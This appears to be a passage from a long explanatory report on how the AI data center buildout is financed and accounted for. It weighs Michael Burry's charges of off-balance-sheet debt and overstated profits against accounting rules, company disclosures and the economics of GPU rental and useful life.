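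For the first 16 years of operations, Meta guarantees a cash payment, up to a cap, if it ends or doesn't renew a lease and certain conditions hold. The amount depends on what the campus is worth at the time. To use invented numbers, if the guaranteed value was $22 billion and the campus was worth $14 billion, Meta would pay $8 billion. Cape Fear Advisors puts the caps on all of Meta's guarantees for other companies at $28 billion, slightly more than the whole bond issue. The bondholders therefore have a lot of protection, but because of the cap and the conditions, they don't have a promise of full repayment.

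**The balance sheet.** Meta keeps three things off its books, for three different reasons.

- It doesn't record the rent because the leases haven't begun.
- It doesn't record the guarantee because it considers a payment improbable, and companies generally record a possible loss of this kind only when they think it probable.
- It doesn't record the bonds because it has concluded that it doesn't control the venture.

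Whether Meta can keep the campus's debts out of its own accounts is contentious. Owning only 20% doesn't settle the question under American rules. A company must include another entity's debts if it has power over the decisions that most affect the entity's results and also bears a significant part of the gains or losses. Meta manages the construction, will be the only tenant and guarantees part of the campus's value, which looks a lot like control. But Blue Owl's funds own most of the campus, and Meta can leave after four years.

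EY, Meta's auditor, accepted Meta's decision to leave the venture's debt off its balance sheet and gave the accounts a clean opinion. But it listed the venture as a critical audit matter, a label for items that require especially difficult judgments. *EY flags Meta's $27 billion data center accounting as high risk* (2026) adds that lawmakers and investors have questioned how much control Meta really has. The columnist at IFR, who had criticized the accounting in 2025, calls the label "a bright red flag". That goes a bit far, because an auditor who thought the accounts were wrong would not have given them a clean opinion. The columnist's underlying complaint is stronger, that keeping the debt off Meta's balance sheet is hard to reconcile with the risk the bondholders thought they were taking.

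The disagreement is about how likely Meta is to leave. If it is almost certain to stay for 20 years, it has in effect bought a campus on credit, but if it might leave in 2033, it is renting and has given the guarantee in exchange for the option to leave. Even when the leases begin, a liability based only on the first four years would be less than half the size of the bond. Payments for later years would stay off Meta's balance sheet unless it was reasonably certain to renew.

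Meta has since made a similar arrangement in Texas. Fitzgerald puts the expected cost of the two projects at $41 billion, of which Meta has agreed to invest 20%, or about $8 billion. Burry's phrase fits Meta better than it fits any other large hyperscaler, and he wrote it four months after the Louisiana deal.

### Burry's later attacks on the financing

On 31 May 2026, Burry published a diagram of how Nvidia's chips "disappear from balance sheets in 8-12 byzantine steps". He wrote that "it is all Fugazi", slang for fake. The Miami Herald's *Michael Burry doubles down on his Nvidia and stock market call* traces these steps.

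1. Nvidia sold more than 100,000 chips for $5.4 billion to Valor Compute Infrastructure, a company set up to hold them, and invested $1.9 billion in the buyer.
2. Valor leased the chips for five years to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.
3. The investment firm Apollo provided $3.5 billion of debt, turned it into securities and sold them to Athene, its own insurance subsidiary.
4. Athene sells retirement annuities to Americans and has moved $217 billion of assets to an affiliated insurer in Bermuda, outside normal American regulation.

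Burry complained that the risk ended up with retirees who didn't know they were carrying it, though he didn't call any of this illegal.

The Fed also found life insurers among the holders of the riskier data center debt, so the general route is real. But the word "disappear" is misleading, because any sale takes goods off the seller's balance sheet, and Valor now owns these chips. Under American accounting rules, xAI would normally record a five-year lease already in use on its own balance sheet. Burry wrote of "tens of billions", but the deal the Miami Herald describes is worth $5.4 billion.

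This one deal also seems to pose little danger to retirees. According to the article, $103 billion of Athene's assets, or 34.7% of its portfolio, have no observable market price, which implies a portfolio of nearly $300 billion. If Athene bought all $3.5 billion of the debt, that would be a little over 1% of that portfolio. Burry's worry makes more sense if it is about insurers buying a great many such deals, whose prices outsiders can't check.

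In August, Burry criticized a plan by Wall Street firms to provide $500 billion to Nvidia's customers for AI infrastructure. Robertson (2026) reports in *Michael Burry doubles down on Nvidia short after $500B chip deal* that Burry called the plan a "Wall Street stunt" with "shades of Enron". The sum equals almost three quarters of all the advanced computing debt issued in the first ten months of the year.

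The comparison with Enron is weak, though. Enron went bankrupt in 2001 after using outside entities to hide its debts, whereas Wall Street announced this program publicly. The more important question is who loses money if Nvidia's customers can't repay, and the $500 billion headline figure doesn't show that.

There is better evidence that Nvidia is taking on its customers' risk. On 17 August it guaranteed up to $105 billion for a campus SB Energy is developing in Ohio, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Nvidia pays if the tenant goes bankrupt or stops paying, and the cap falls over 20 years. Its earlier guarantees for other companies totaled $3.5 billion. This contract raises the guarantees in the rebuilt Fed total from $115 billion to $220 billion.

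On 21 August, Burry compared the buildout to the years before 2008. "The shenanigans are apparent today for those that care to look," he wrote, as quoted in *Michael Burry Says the AI Buildout Is Repeating 2008* (Moadel, 2026). He pointed to special-purpose companies, off-balance-sheet borrowing and insurers owned by the firms whose debt they buy. He also said that a growing share of Nvidia's future revenue was "majority financed in a circular arrangement", meaning that Nvidia provides some of the money used to buy its chips.

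Three months later the ECB made a similar comparison, seeing parallels with both the dotcom and subprime bubbles. Its economists listed debt-like obligations that aren't recorded as debt, revenue that flows back to whoever paid it, credit ratings that investors may not believe, loans that outlast the equipment they paid for, and borrowing that builds up outside banks. Lichtenberg recalls that in December 2007 Citigroup had to take back $49 billion of assets from off-balance-sheet vehicles it had built.

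The ECB makes a more cautious claim about circular financing than Burry does. The foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that such financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge", but does not show that it funds any particular share of Nvidia's revenue.

Another important difference from 2008 is that the Louisiana project borrowed by issuing bonds, whose holders can't simply demand early repayment. Citigroup's vehicles relied on short-term loans and got into trouble within weeks when lenders refused to renew them. A disappointment in AI would therefore probably produce losses more slowly.

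The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says that this makes stress in one area more likely to reach others. Just before the report was published, companies on the Nasdaq, the American exchange where most large technology firms trade, lost more than $4 trillion of value in a week, and the Bank found only limited effects on other markets. That is reassuring about falling share prices, but it is little evidence of what would happen if large borrowers stopped paying.

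### Who can carry the debt

The companies' defenders have a good case that most hyperscalers can carry their debt. Amazon and Alphabet together generated about $347 billion in operating cash over the past twelve months. The recorded debt of all seven companies in the Fed's count is roughly $800 billion, or a little over two years of operating cash from those two alone. The hyperscalers' credit is strong enough that developers use it to finance weaker projects. The arrangements are also legal and disclosed, so Cape Fear Advisors could rebuild the Fed's total from public filings.

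Readers of Meta's accounts can learn that a guarantee exists but not what it will cost. Barr warned that such opacity can make market selloffs worse, "as it is hard to know where risk resides".

The answer works much less well for Oracle. It plans to raise $40 billion of debt and equity in its current financial year to help fund $70 billion of capex, Moadel reports, so more than half the money will come from outside the company. Oracle told investors in October that it expected positive free cash flow again by 2028. Until then, it wants suppliers to finance some equipment and customers to pay in advance. This reduces the cash Oracle needs up front but makes its buildout depend on the financial health of those suppliers and customers.

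Companies that rent out GPUs, often called neoclouds, are in an even weaker position because they have no large older business to cover their costs. The neocloud Nebius has raised money from Nvidia and through convertible debt, and it also has leases that haven't begun. The investor Jim Chanos, who bets against some of these firms, argues that housing chips is becoming a commodity business and that the profits will go to whoever uses the chips to make something valuable.

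Roytburg (2025) reports in *An AI super-bull who just backed the Nvidia-Groq deal* that Alex Davis, an AI enthusiast who runs the investment firm Disruptive, predicted a "significant financing crisis" among speculative data center developers as early as 2027 or 2028. Davis expected hyperscalers to own their data centers, leaving these developers without tenants. So far that part looks wrong, since five of the largest companies have promised $1.3 trillion in future rent. Developers are most at risk if they build before one of these companies signs a lease.

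Much of the lending to these weaker borrowers is private credit, which means loans from investment funds rather than from banks or the public bond market. These loans rarely trade, so signs of trouble don't show up in a daily price. The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt vehicles hold the riskier slices of data center debt. The largest American banks also have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, utilities and private credit vehicles.

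## Depreciation schedules and the charge that profits are overstated

Burry's charge against the hyperscalers' accounts, which he posted on X on 10 November 2025, has three steps.

1. The companies have lengthened the useful lives of their servers and networking equipment, typically from three or four years to five or six.
2. AI hardware is worth using for only two or three years, because Nvidia brings out better chips that often.
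3. So the companies charge too little depreciation each year and report too much profit.

The companies' own filings confirm that they lengthened the useful lives of their hardware, and their profits are overstated if AI hardware really is finished after two or three years. The charge therefore depends mostly on how long the hardware lasts. In a post quoted by CNBC, Burry wrote that buying chips on "a 2-3 yr product cycle" shouldn't lead to longer useful lives. But a product cycle is the time between one model and the next, not the time for which a buyer can profitably use the old one. Phone makers release new models every year, and plenty of people keep theirs for four. Burry's argument also requires new chips to be so much better that the old ones are no longer profitable to run. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) reports rental prices for older chips that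 are evidence against this.

### Burry's numbers

Burry estimates that depreciation will be understated by $176 billion from 2026 through 2028. Parker's *The Useful Life Question* lists the five companies Burry meant as Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle. Burry estimates that Oracle's 2028 profit would be overstated by 26.9% and Meta's by 20.8%. If those percentages are measured against true profit, correcting the overstatement would reduce reported profit by about 21% at Oracle and about 17% at Meta.

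Mishra reports that by February 2026 Burry had raised his estimate of the average profit overstatement to 24%, and of Oracle's to between 48% and 62%, depending on how long its servers last. Mishra adds that the companies' profitability "would vanish" if they depreciated AI chips over 2.5 years. That can't be right on Burry's numbers, because correcting a 24% overstatement would remove about 19% of reported profit, and correcting Oracle's would remove no more than 38%.

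Burry also projected that by the end of 2028 the companies' balance sheets would overstate their assets by $226 billion. He conceded that a $50 billion write-off looks small beside a company worth $3 trillion, but said "it will loom larger should it come to that."

Outsiders can't fully check Burry's figures because his posts gave totals and percentages without the purchases, existing equipment and retirement dates behind them. His fuller analysis is in his newsletter, which costs $379 a year, according to Dubach's *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*. Parker, who runs the investment firm Buxton Helmsley, is broadly sympathetic to Burry's concern but declines to endorse the dollar figures. He warns against using them without a full model that ties each year's hardware purchases to a depreciation schedule at each company.

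### What happens when a company buys $100 billion of servers every year

A simple example helps show whether $176 billion is plausible. Suppose a company starts with no servers and buys $100 billion worth on the first day of every year. It depreciates them in equal amounts over six years, but Burry thinks it should use three. Figures are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Depreciation on a six-year life | Depreciation on a three-year life | Profit overstated by | Excess value on the balance sheet |
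|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 66.7 | 100 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 100 | 16.7 | 150 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 150 |

If Burry is right about the three years, the company overstates its profit by $50 billion in the third year. After that the gap shrinks, because annual depreciation has stopped rising under the three-year schedule but is still rising under the six-year one. From the sixth year on, depreciation is $100 billion a year under both schedules, and profit is correct. But the balance sheet still overstates the value of the servers by $150 billion, and will until the company buys less or writes them down.

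So a longer schedule can overstate profit year after year only if purchases keep growing. If they grew by 30% a year instead of staying flat, the company would buy $371 billion of servers in year six. Its depreciation that year would be about $213 billion on the six-year schedule and $292 billion on the three-year one. The gap of almost $80 billion would keep growing with purchases. The hyperscalers are in this position now because their capex is still growing fast.

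In the flat example, the overstatement adds up to $100 billion over the first three years. For it to reach Burry's $176 billion, the five companies together would have to buy about $176 billion of short-lived servers a year. If they bought the servers evenly through each year rather than all on the first day, they would have to buy about $235 billion a year.

If Burry's view of the chips is right, both sums are probably too low now. Four of the five companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. If they spend half of that on servers that last three years, and keep buying at the same rate, they would understate depreciation by roughly $270 billion to $370 billion over three years. Burry's estimate was reasonable in late 2025 for someone who accepted his view of the chips.

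Friedman started from a rough total of $600 billion in GPU purchases and reached a figure similar to Burry's, $50 billion to $60 billion a year. This gives some support to the arithmetic but is no evidence of how long the chips last, because Friedman assumed a life of three years instead of six.

In the same example, if the company went back to a four-year life, its depreciation over the first three years would rise by $50 billion, half of the $100 billion. The other $50 billion appears only if AI servers wear out a year sooner than even the old four-year schedules assumed. Someone could therefore think that the companies should never have lengthened their schedules and still reject much of Burry's estimate.

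### What American accounting rules allow

A company must depreciate equipment over the period in which it expects to benefit from it, so it has to estimate that period rather than look it up in a table. Auditors must gather evidence that the estimate is reasonable, which includes testing management's data and assumptions.

When a company changes its estimate of an asset's useful life, it applies the new life from then on and leaves its past profits as reported. It has to disclose how much the change affected that year's profit and earnings per share. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) says that a longer life is a change in an estimate, not the correction of an error, if new information supports it.

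Because a change in useful life applies only to future years, a company that lengthens its schedule partway through can temporarily report higher profit than it would have under either schedule alone. If the company in the earlier example first depreciates its $6 billion of servers over four years, it charges $1.5 billion a year and has $3 billion left after two years. If it then decides the servers will last six years in total, it spreads that $3 billion over the remaining four years and charges $750 million a year. It would have charged $1 billion a year if it had chosen six years at the start.

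Shortening the assumed life of servers raises annual depreciation and so lowers profit. If a company plans to depreciate its servers over six years, then decides after two that they will last only three in total, it has to charge the remaining $4 billion in a single year.

Companies also choose how to spread the charges over an asset's life. Hyperscalers generally use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year, but the rules permit any systematic and rational method, including one that charges more at the beginning. National Law Review cites a report that Nvidia's H100 systems sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. A six-year straight-line schedule leaves half the cost on the books after three years, so it is too slow by that measure. A three-year schedule would be too fast, because it would leave nothing on the books for machines that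 buyers will still pay for. Six years could therefore be the right useful life even if straight-line depreciation charges too little in the early years.

Companies must write down equipment that has lost its value, but the test for doing so is lenient. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, explains that a company compares the equipment's book value with all the cash it expects from using and selling it, without discounting the cash from later years. Suppose some servers have a book value of $3 billion, and a buyer would pay $2 billion for them. If the company expects them to bring in $3.1 billion, it records no loss. If it expects $2.9 billion, it must write them down to $2 billion and record the full $1 billion loss at once.

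Companies usually test for impairment on groups of assets, so profitable equipment can hide a loss in value on some of the chips. The absence of a write-down is therefore weak evidence that the chips are worth what the accounts show.

### What the companies changed

The table lists the changes whose effects the companies disclosed. Parker documents the changes at Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, and Behind the Balance Sheet, a newsletter on company accounts, quotes Oracle's filing. The final 2025 figures for the two most recent server changes come from Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* and *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

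| Company | In effect from | Equipment | Old and new life (years) | Effect on the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | July 2022 | Servers and network equipment | 4 → 6 | Operating income up about $3.7 billion in the first year (forecast) |
| Alphabet | January 2023 | Servers; some network equipment | 4 → 6; 5 → 6 | Depreciation down $3.9 billion, net income up $3.0 billion in 2023 |
| Amazon | January 2024 | Servers | 5 → 6 | Operating income up about $0.9 billion in the first quarter (forecast) |
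| Oracle | June 2024 | Servers and networking equipment | 5 → 6 | Operating expenses down $733 million, net income up $573 million in the first year |
| Amazon | January 2025 | Some servers and networking equipment | 6 → 5 | Depreciation up $1.4 billion, net income down $1.0 billion in 2025 |
| Meta | January 2025 | Most servers and network assets | 5 → 5.5 | Depreciation down $2.92 billion, net income up $2.59 billion in 2025 |
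| Microsoft | July 2026 | Data center and office buildings | 15 → 25 | "Minimal" benefit to operating income |

Meta had been lengthening its schedule in small steps since 2022, when it added six months to a four-year life, according to The Stack's *Meta extends server life again*. Companies other than the hyperscalers have done the same. Public companies changed useful lives 79 times in 2024, the most since at least 2020, and many of them lengthened the lives of servers and networking equipment, according to a press article that Low (2025) reposted.

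The timing of Microsoft's change weakens Burry's accusation. The change took effect five months before the release of ChatGPT, when the company's data centers held mostly ordinary servers, so it is hard to see as a scheme to hide the cost of an AI boom that hadn't started. A fairer criticism is that the companies based the six-year figure on their experience with ordinary servers and kept it when they began buying far more expensive GPUs.

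Burry also wrote that "all the hyperscalers" had extended useful lives, but by the time he posted, Amazon had already cut the useful life of some of its equipment from six years back to five. In its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, Amazon attributes this to "the increased pace of technology development, particularly in the area of artificial intelligence". It had also decided to retire some equipment early, which cost about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024.

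Amazon's experience supports Burry on the direction of change. The company, which runs one of the world's largest server fleets, concluded that AI was making some equipment obsolete sooner. But it went back only to a five-year schedule, much longer than Burry's two or three years, and only for some of its equipment.

Amazon's change also added more to depreciation each quarter, rising from $217 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $280 million in the second and $392 million in the third. The full-year total was about $1.4 billion, which leaves about $500 million for the fourth quarter. Amazon had expected a total of about $0.7 billion. The final figure includes equipment that Amazon bought during 2025, which may account for much of the difference, because a one-year change in useful life adds more depreciation as the fleet grows.

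### Amazon and Meta in the same month

Amazon's cut and Meta's extension both took effect on 1 January 2025. Parker considers this the most important fact in the debate. Two companies with similar hardware looked at the same public evidence and moved in opposite directions, both with their auditors' approval. He concludes that the resulting difference in profits comes from the discretion companies have in making the estimate, not from economics.

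That goes too far, because Amazon and Meta use their servers differently. Amazon rents computing power to outside customers, who can ask for the latest chips. Meta, which Rajgopal chose to study partly because it doesn't rent out its computing power, can move an old chip to an easier job, such as ranking advertisements, where no outside customer depends on its speed. A longer useful life could therefore be sensible at Meta.

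A longer schedule could also be convenient. Meta added $1.00 to its 2025 earnings per share by lengthening one by six months. Meta (2025) told investors in advance to expect about $2.9 billion less depreciation, and attributed the change to an assessment of its servers' useful lives. It didn't publish the assessment, so outsiders who see Amazon and Meta disagree can't tell which of them, if either, is wrong.

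### What Microsoft changed in July 2026

Microsoft's latest depreciation change affects buildings, not chips. On a call with analysts on 29 July 2026, Microsoft (2026) said it was extending the useful lives of its data centers and office buildings from 15 years to 25. It did not change the useful life of its servers.

A longer estimated building life barely changes profit, but it can lower reported capex. Under American rules, a lease that covers most of a building's economic life counts as a finance lease, and companies commonly set the threshold at 75%. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year building life but only 60% of a 25-year one. In the second case, the lease can count as an operating lease, or ordinary renting, which Microsoft leaves out of its capex.

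Microsoft's expected capex for 2026 therefore fell from $190 billion to $175 billion, with "no change in actual spending" (Fortune, 2026). Comparisons with earlier years have to allow for this. For example, the 30% growth in its third-quarter capex is based on a figure that leaves out some leases and an earlier one that would have included them.

This is the closest any of the companies has come to what Burry predicted in February, a new adjustment that makes the buildout look smaller. But Microsoft announced the change and said how large it was. The change will also tend to lower Microsoft's free cash flow, another figure that investors watch, because rent on an operating lease comes out of operating cash flow, whereas most of a finance lease payment counts as repaying debt.

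### The Footnotes Analyst's reply

The most careful answer to Burry is *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026), by Steve Cooper of The Footnotes Analyst, a website for investors about company accounts. Cooper isn't persuaded that the useful lives the companies assume are unreasonable, and he thinks the argument over them misses worse problems in the accounting rules.

He begins by saying that a server's useful life is how long the company expects to use it, not how long the machine can run. If two companies buy the same server for $60,000, one might plan to sell it after three years for $30,000, while the other plans to run it for six years until it is worthless. The first spreads $30,000 over three years and the second spreads $60,000 over six, so both record $10,000 of depreciation a year. A shorter useful life therefore doesn't have to mean a higher annual charge, provided the old equipment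 still sells for a good price.

Cooper also thinks managers have a reason to estimate equipment lives realistically. If they choose too long a life, they will later have to raise depreciation or take a loss when they retire equipment early, and explain it to investors. He cites Amazon's $920 million charge as an example.

How well this discipline works depends on what companies do with old servers. If a company on a six-year schedule switches its servers off after three years, it must immediately write off the half of their cost still on the books. In the $100 billion example, the overstatement would then reverse in year four, and everyone would notice. The overstatement can build up for longer if the company keeps weak servers running on easy work, where they earn something but less than the accounts assume. The lenient write-down test allows this, and fast-growing purchases help to hide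 it. Cooper acknowledges that companies may exclude losses on disposal from the adjusted profits they present to investors.

He sees a bigger fault in American rules, which don't require componentisation (depreciating the parts of an asset separately). International rules require it for every significant part, and an airliner is the classic example. Suppose that $6 billion of equipment consists of $4 billion of chips that last four years and $2 billion of racks, cabling and power gear that lasts ten. The average life, weighted by cost, is six years, so a company that treats the equipment as one asset charges $1 billion a year. A company that separates the parts charges $1 billion for the chips and $200 million for the rest. Its depreciation is 20% higher in each of the first four years, even though both companies make the same forecast for every part.

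Cooper accepts that early depreciation on AI infrastructure "may well be lower" than separate schedules would produce. Cooper therefore concedes a good part of Burry's conclusion that current profits are too high, but rejects his explanation. The concession is far too small to support Burry's estimate, because his three-year life doubles the yearly charge.

The other fault Cooper names is that companies apply changes in useful life only from the present onward. As the example of the $750 million charge showed, a company that lengthens an asset's life gets a temporary boost to profit on top of the permanent reduction in annual depreciation. Because the company doesn't restate earlier years, an investor comparing annual profits can mistake the boost for growth.

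### Whether any of this is fraud

A manager can honestly choose to depreciate chips over six years, have decent reasons for it and turn out to be wrong. Optimistic estimates like this are common in company accounts. The estimate becomes misleading if the company leaves out facts that would change how investors read it, such as its engineers' existing plan to replace the chips after three years. It is fraud only if someone knows the figure is false, or is reckless about whether it is, and uses it to deceive investors.

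Burry's public evidence consists of the companies' depreciation schedules and the speed at which Nvidia releases new chips. At best, this could show that the companies were too optimistic. To show that they misled anyone, he would need evidence such as their internal replacement plans or records of how much they use older chips. To show fraud, he would need evidence of what managers knew. He has published none of this. Even 24/7 Wall St.'s *Michael Burry Just Exposed How Big Tech Is Inflating AI Profits* (2025), which is very sympathetic to him, describes the practice as aggressive lengthening of the schedules and "not outright Enron-level fabrication".

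Burry's word in February, "hide", is also hard to defend for the changes themselves. The companies announced them, usually in an earnings release or on an analyst call, and estimated their effect.

But his complaint has some merit, because the required disclosure covers only the effect at the time of the change, and the benefit keeps growing afterwards. A company that buys $100 billion of servers a year records $8.3 billion less depreciation in the first year with a six-year life than with a four-year one, $16.7 billion less in the second and $25 billion less in the third. Alphabet's figure of $3.9 billion is for 2023, and its spending has multiplied since then. The rules don't require Alphabet to disclose the current benefit of the longer life.

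### What investors can't see, and what regulators have done

The accounts give outsiders little detail. Amazon reported its servers and networking equipment as a single line, worth $172.5 billion before depreciation at the end of 2025, in the filing that edgar.tools reproduces. Meta reported $98.0 billion in the same way, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. Alphabet said only that servers and network equipment made up about 60% of its technical infrastructure (edgar.tools, 2026).

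Spreading Meta's $98.0 billion evenly over 5.5 years gives depreciation of about $18 billion a year, while spreading it over three years gives about $33 billion. The $15 billion difference is a poor measure of how far Meta's profit is wrong, because the $98.0 billion line doesn't separate AI chips from ordinary servers, or new equipment from equipment that Meta has already fully depreciated.

Companies don't depreciate assets until they put them into service, and they often buy GPUs while a data center is still under construction. According to the same filings, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had about $201 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of 2025, up from $124 billion a year earlier. Much of this is buildings, and the accounting is proper. But depreciation will rise steeply as the sites open, regardless of who is right about how long the chips last.

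American regulators have started to look at data center accounting, but their public steps have involved research and disclosure, not enforcement. On 6 April 2026 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the American rules, announced a research project on data infrastructure investments and nontraditional lending. Depreciation periods for servers are one possible subject, according to CFO Brew's *FASB is analyzing data center accounting trends* (2026). The staff will report to the board, which will decide whether to go further, but FASB gave no date for that. It went further on lending in May, when it voted to add a project on private credit disclosures to its agenda, according to Bloomberg Law's *Private Credit Disclosure Is Focus of Accounting Board Project* (2026).

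The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has concentrated on financing. EY's *2025 AICPA & CIMA Conference on Current SEC and PCAOB Developments* (2025) records a member of the SEC's accounting staff explaining how to decide which company must put a data center on its books. In May 2026, Sheri York, an SEC deputy chief accountant, called for "clear disclosure" of data center financing deals, according to Iacone's *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing* (2026). These remarks apply to arrangements like Meta's in Louisiana, not to how long a server lasts.

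The most specific proposal on useful lives came from Raymond Gillis, a member of the public from Melrose, Massachusetts. In July 2026 he asked the SEC to make companies list their AI equipment by the year they put it into service, with its original cost, remaining book value, use and retirements. He also wants each company to state how much its profit would fall if the equipment lasted a year less (Gillis, 2026, *Petition for Rulemaking Pursuant to SEC Rule 192*).

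The second figure would be easy to produce and very informative. On $1 trillion of servers, cutting the useful life from six years to five raises the yearly depreciation charge from $167 billion to $200 billion. This is in line with the estimate by SiliconANGLE (2025) that a one-year change on that scale moves operating income by tens of billions of dollars. With Gillis's list of equipment by age, investors could also check whether the companies really keep their AI servers for five or six years, without relying on Burry's newsletter or the companies' own claims.

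## How long AI chips keep earning money

Burry's claim that the hyperscalers overstate their profits depends on AI chips lasting only two or three years. But a chip's "life" can mean three different things, which people on both sides often confuse.

- A chip's physical life is how long it works before it breaks.
- Its useful life is the depreciation period its owner chooses, usually five or six years at the hyperscalers.
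- Its economic life is how long it earns more than it costs to run.

A chip can stop earning money while it still works, or keep earning money for years after its value in the accounts has reached zero. Burry claims that the economic life of AI chips is much shorter than the useful life companies use in their accounts.

Physical wear probably doesn't limit how long AI chips earn money, though there is little public evidence. *GATE* (2025), which models the economics of AI automation, draws on a study of 18,688 GPUs in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Those GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before they failed, and replacements installed in 2017 often lasted more than three. The paper therefore assumes that 30% of chips fail each year. At that rate, fewer than one in five would still work after six years, and a six-year depreciation schedule would be far too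 long. But Titan's chips were an early design, and many later ones have held up well. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes running a large language model on second-hand V100s, an Nvidia chip that the paper dates to May 2018, bought in bulk for $60 each.

### The running-cost test

An owner deciding whether to keep a chip can ignore what it cost, because that money is gone either way. It makes sense to keep the chip as long as

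rent per hour × share of hours rented > power + space + upkeep per hour.

Suppose an owner put an H100, the Nvidia chip that became the industry standard in 2023, into service in October 2023 at a cost of $32,500. On 16 October 2026, when the chip was about three years old, completed rentals of H100s from neoclouds averaged $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

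- **Space** costs about 35 cents an hour. *Unit Economics*, an anonymous online guide, gets this from 1.4 kilowatts of data center capacity per H100 at the average American rate of $184 per kilowatt per month, before electricity.
- **Power** costs about 20 cents. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) multiplies a chip's power draw by an allowance for cooling and other overhead, and then by the price of electricity. The 20 cents assumes 40% overhead and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.
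- **Upkeep** costs about 11 cents, using the same paper's allowance of 3% of the purchase price each year.

The H100 therefore costs about 66 cents an hour to run. The table shows what the owner has left each year at different rents, assuming the 66 cents is owed every hour, even when no one is renting the chip.

| Rent per hour | Yearly surplus if rented 60% of the time | Yearly surplus if rented 90% of the time |
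|---|---|---|
| $2.74 (October 2026) | $8,600 | $15,800 |
| $1.37 (half of that) | $1,400 | $5,000 |
| $1.00 | −$500 | $2,100 |

At October's rent, this chip easily covers its running costs, but recovering the purchase price is harder. On a six-year schedule, the three-year-old chip is still on the books at $16,250. At October's rent, the owner would earn that back in about one year at 90% use, or just under two at 60%. If the rent halved now and stayed there, the owner would fall slightly short over the remaining three years at 90% use, and would recover only about $4,300 at 60%. So the six-year schedule works for this H100 if rents hold up for another year or two, but the owner could fall far short of recovering the $16,250 if they collapse sooner.

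### Why chips might age quickly

Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips every year. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked that once the Blackwell generation was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away" (quoted by the blogger dshr, 2026, in *Mind The GAAP Again*). Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Amazon acted on a similar worry about equipment becoming outdated when it retired some early and cut the useful life of some servers to five years.

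*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) theorizes that AI assets lose value mainly because competitors and technology advance, and only secondarily because the assets wear out. If this is right, slower progress would lengthen a chip's economic life.

Nvidia said on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, that its newest system, Vera Rubin, processes 30 times as much per megawatt as the previous generation, Grace Blackwell Ultra.

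Independent measurements of earlier chips show much smaller gains. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) ran a mid-sized open model on single chips and estimated the dollar value of the work completed, minus the cost of doing it, per unit of energy. The B200, a Blackwell chip, scored 33% higher than the H100, and the H200 scored slightly lower than the H100, but the margins of error overlap. Nvidia's claim is about a newer system, so it and the paper could both be right. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every job will get the gain Nvidia advertises.

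Better energy efficiency alone also isn't enough reason to retire the H100 in the example. Its electricity costs only about 20 cents an hour, so even a replacement that used no power would save the owner only that much.

The argument is stronger where a site has run out of power. In *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?*, Brightman (2026) imagines a 50-megawatt data center that can't draw any more from the grid. If new chips do twice as much computing per watt, the owner can double the site's output only by replacing the old ones. Keeping an old chip then costs the owner whatever a new one could have earned in its place, in addition to the old chip's running costs.

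Rental prices give a rough idea of when this matters. On 7 September 2026, H100s rented for $3.28 an hour and B200s for $6.75, according to Ornn, a trading platform for computing power quoted in a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The H100 brought in $2.34 an hour per kilowatt of capacity. Suppose a B200 needs 2 kilowatts and costs $75,000, one eighth of the $600,000 that *DumpsterCluster* gives for an eight-chip system. If the owner recovers that price over six years, the B200 earns $2.66 per kilowatt after the purchase price is deducted, so the owner should switch. If the owner has only three years, it earns $1.95, and the old H100 should stay.

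So at September's prices, replacing old chips early made sense only if the new ones would last well beyond three years. Tunguz writes in *The GPU Revenue Ladder* that the B200's rent on Ornn's index had reached $8.77 by 20 October. At that price, replacing H100s with B200s pays on either schedule, unless the H100's rent also rises above $4. The owner would still have to find B200s to buy, and could sell the H100s or move them to a site with spare power. dshr doubts that moving them will be easy, because Nvidia's racks need much more careful cooling and housing than the bitcoin-mining machines that owners ship around in containers.

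### Brightman's three years

The best-known estimate that AI chips have a short economic life comes from Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates. Tully (2026) brought the estimate to a wide audience that April in the Fortune article *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*. Brightman's method has three steps.

1. Estimate a year's revenue from one H100 by multiplying the hourly rent by 8,760 hours and assuming that customers rent it 60% of the time.
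2. Subtract operating costs, one fifth of the purchase price for depreciation, and a charge of 8% of the chip's remaining book value for the money tied up in it.
3. Find the year in which the result turns negative.

Tully reports that an H100 made $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%, and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, a return of minus 34%. Brightman concludes that the chip's productive life is closer to three years than five.

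This is a much stricter test than whether the chip covers its running costs. Brightman says the H100 stays in service in year four because it still covers those costs. He argues that it no longer earns a return on the money invested, which matters to shareholders but is no reason to switch it off.

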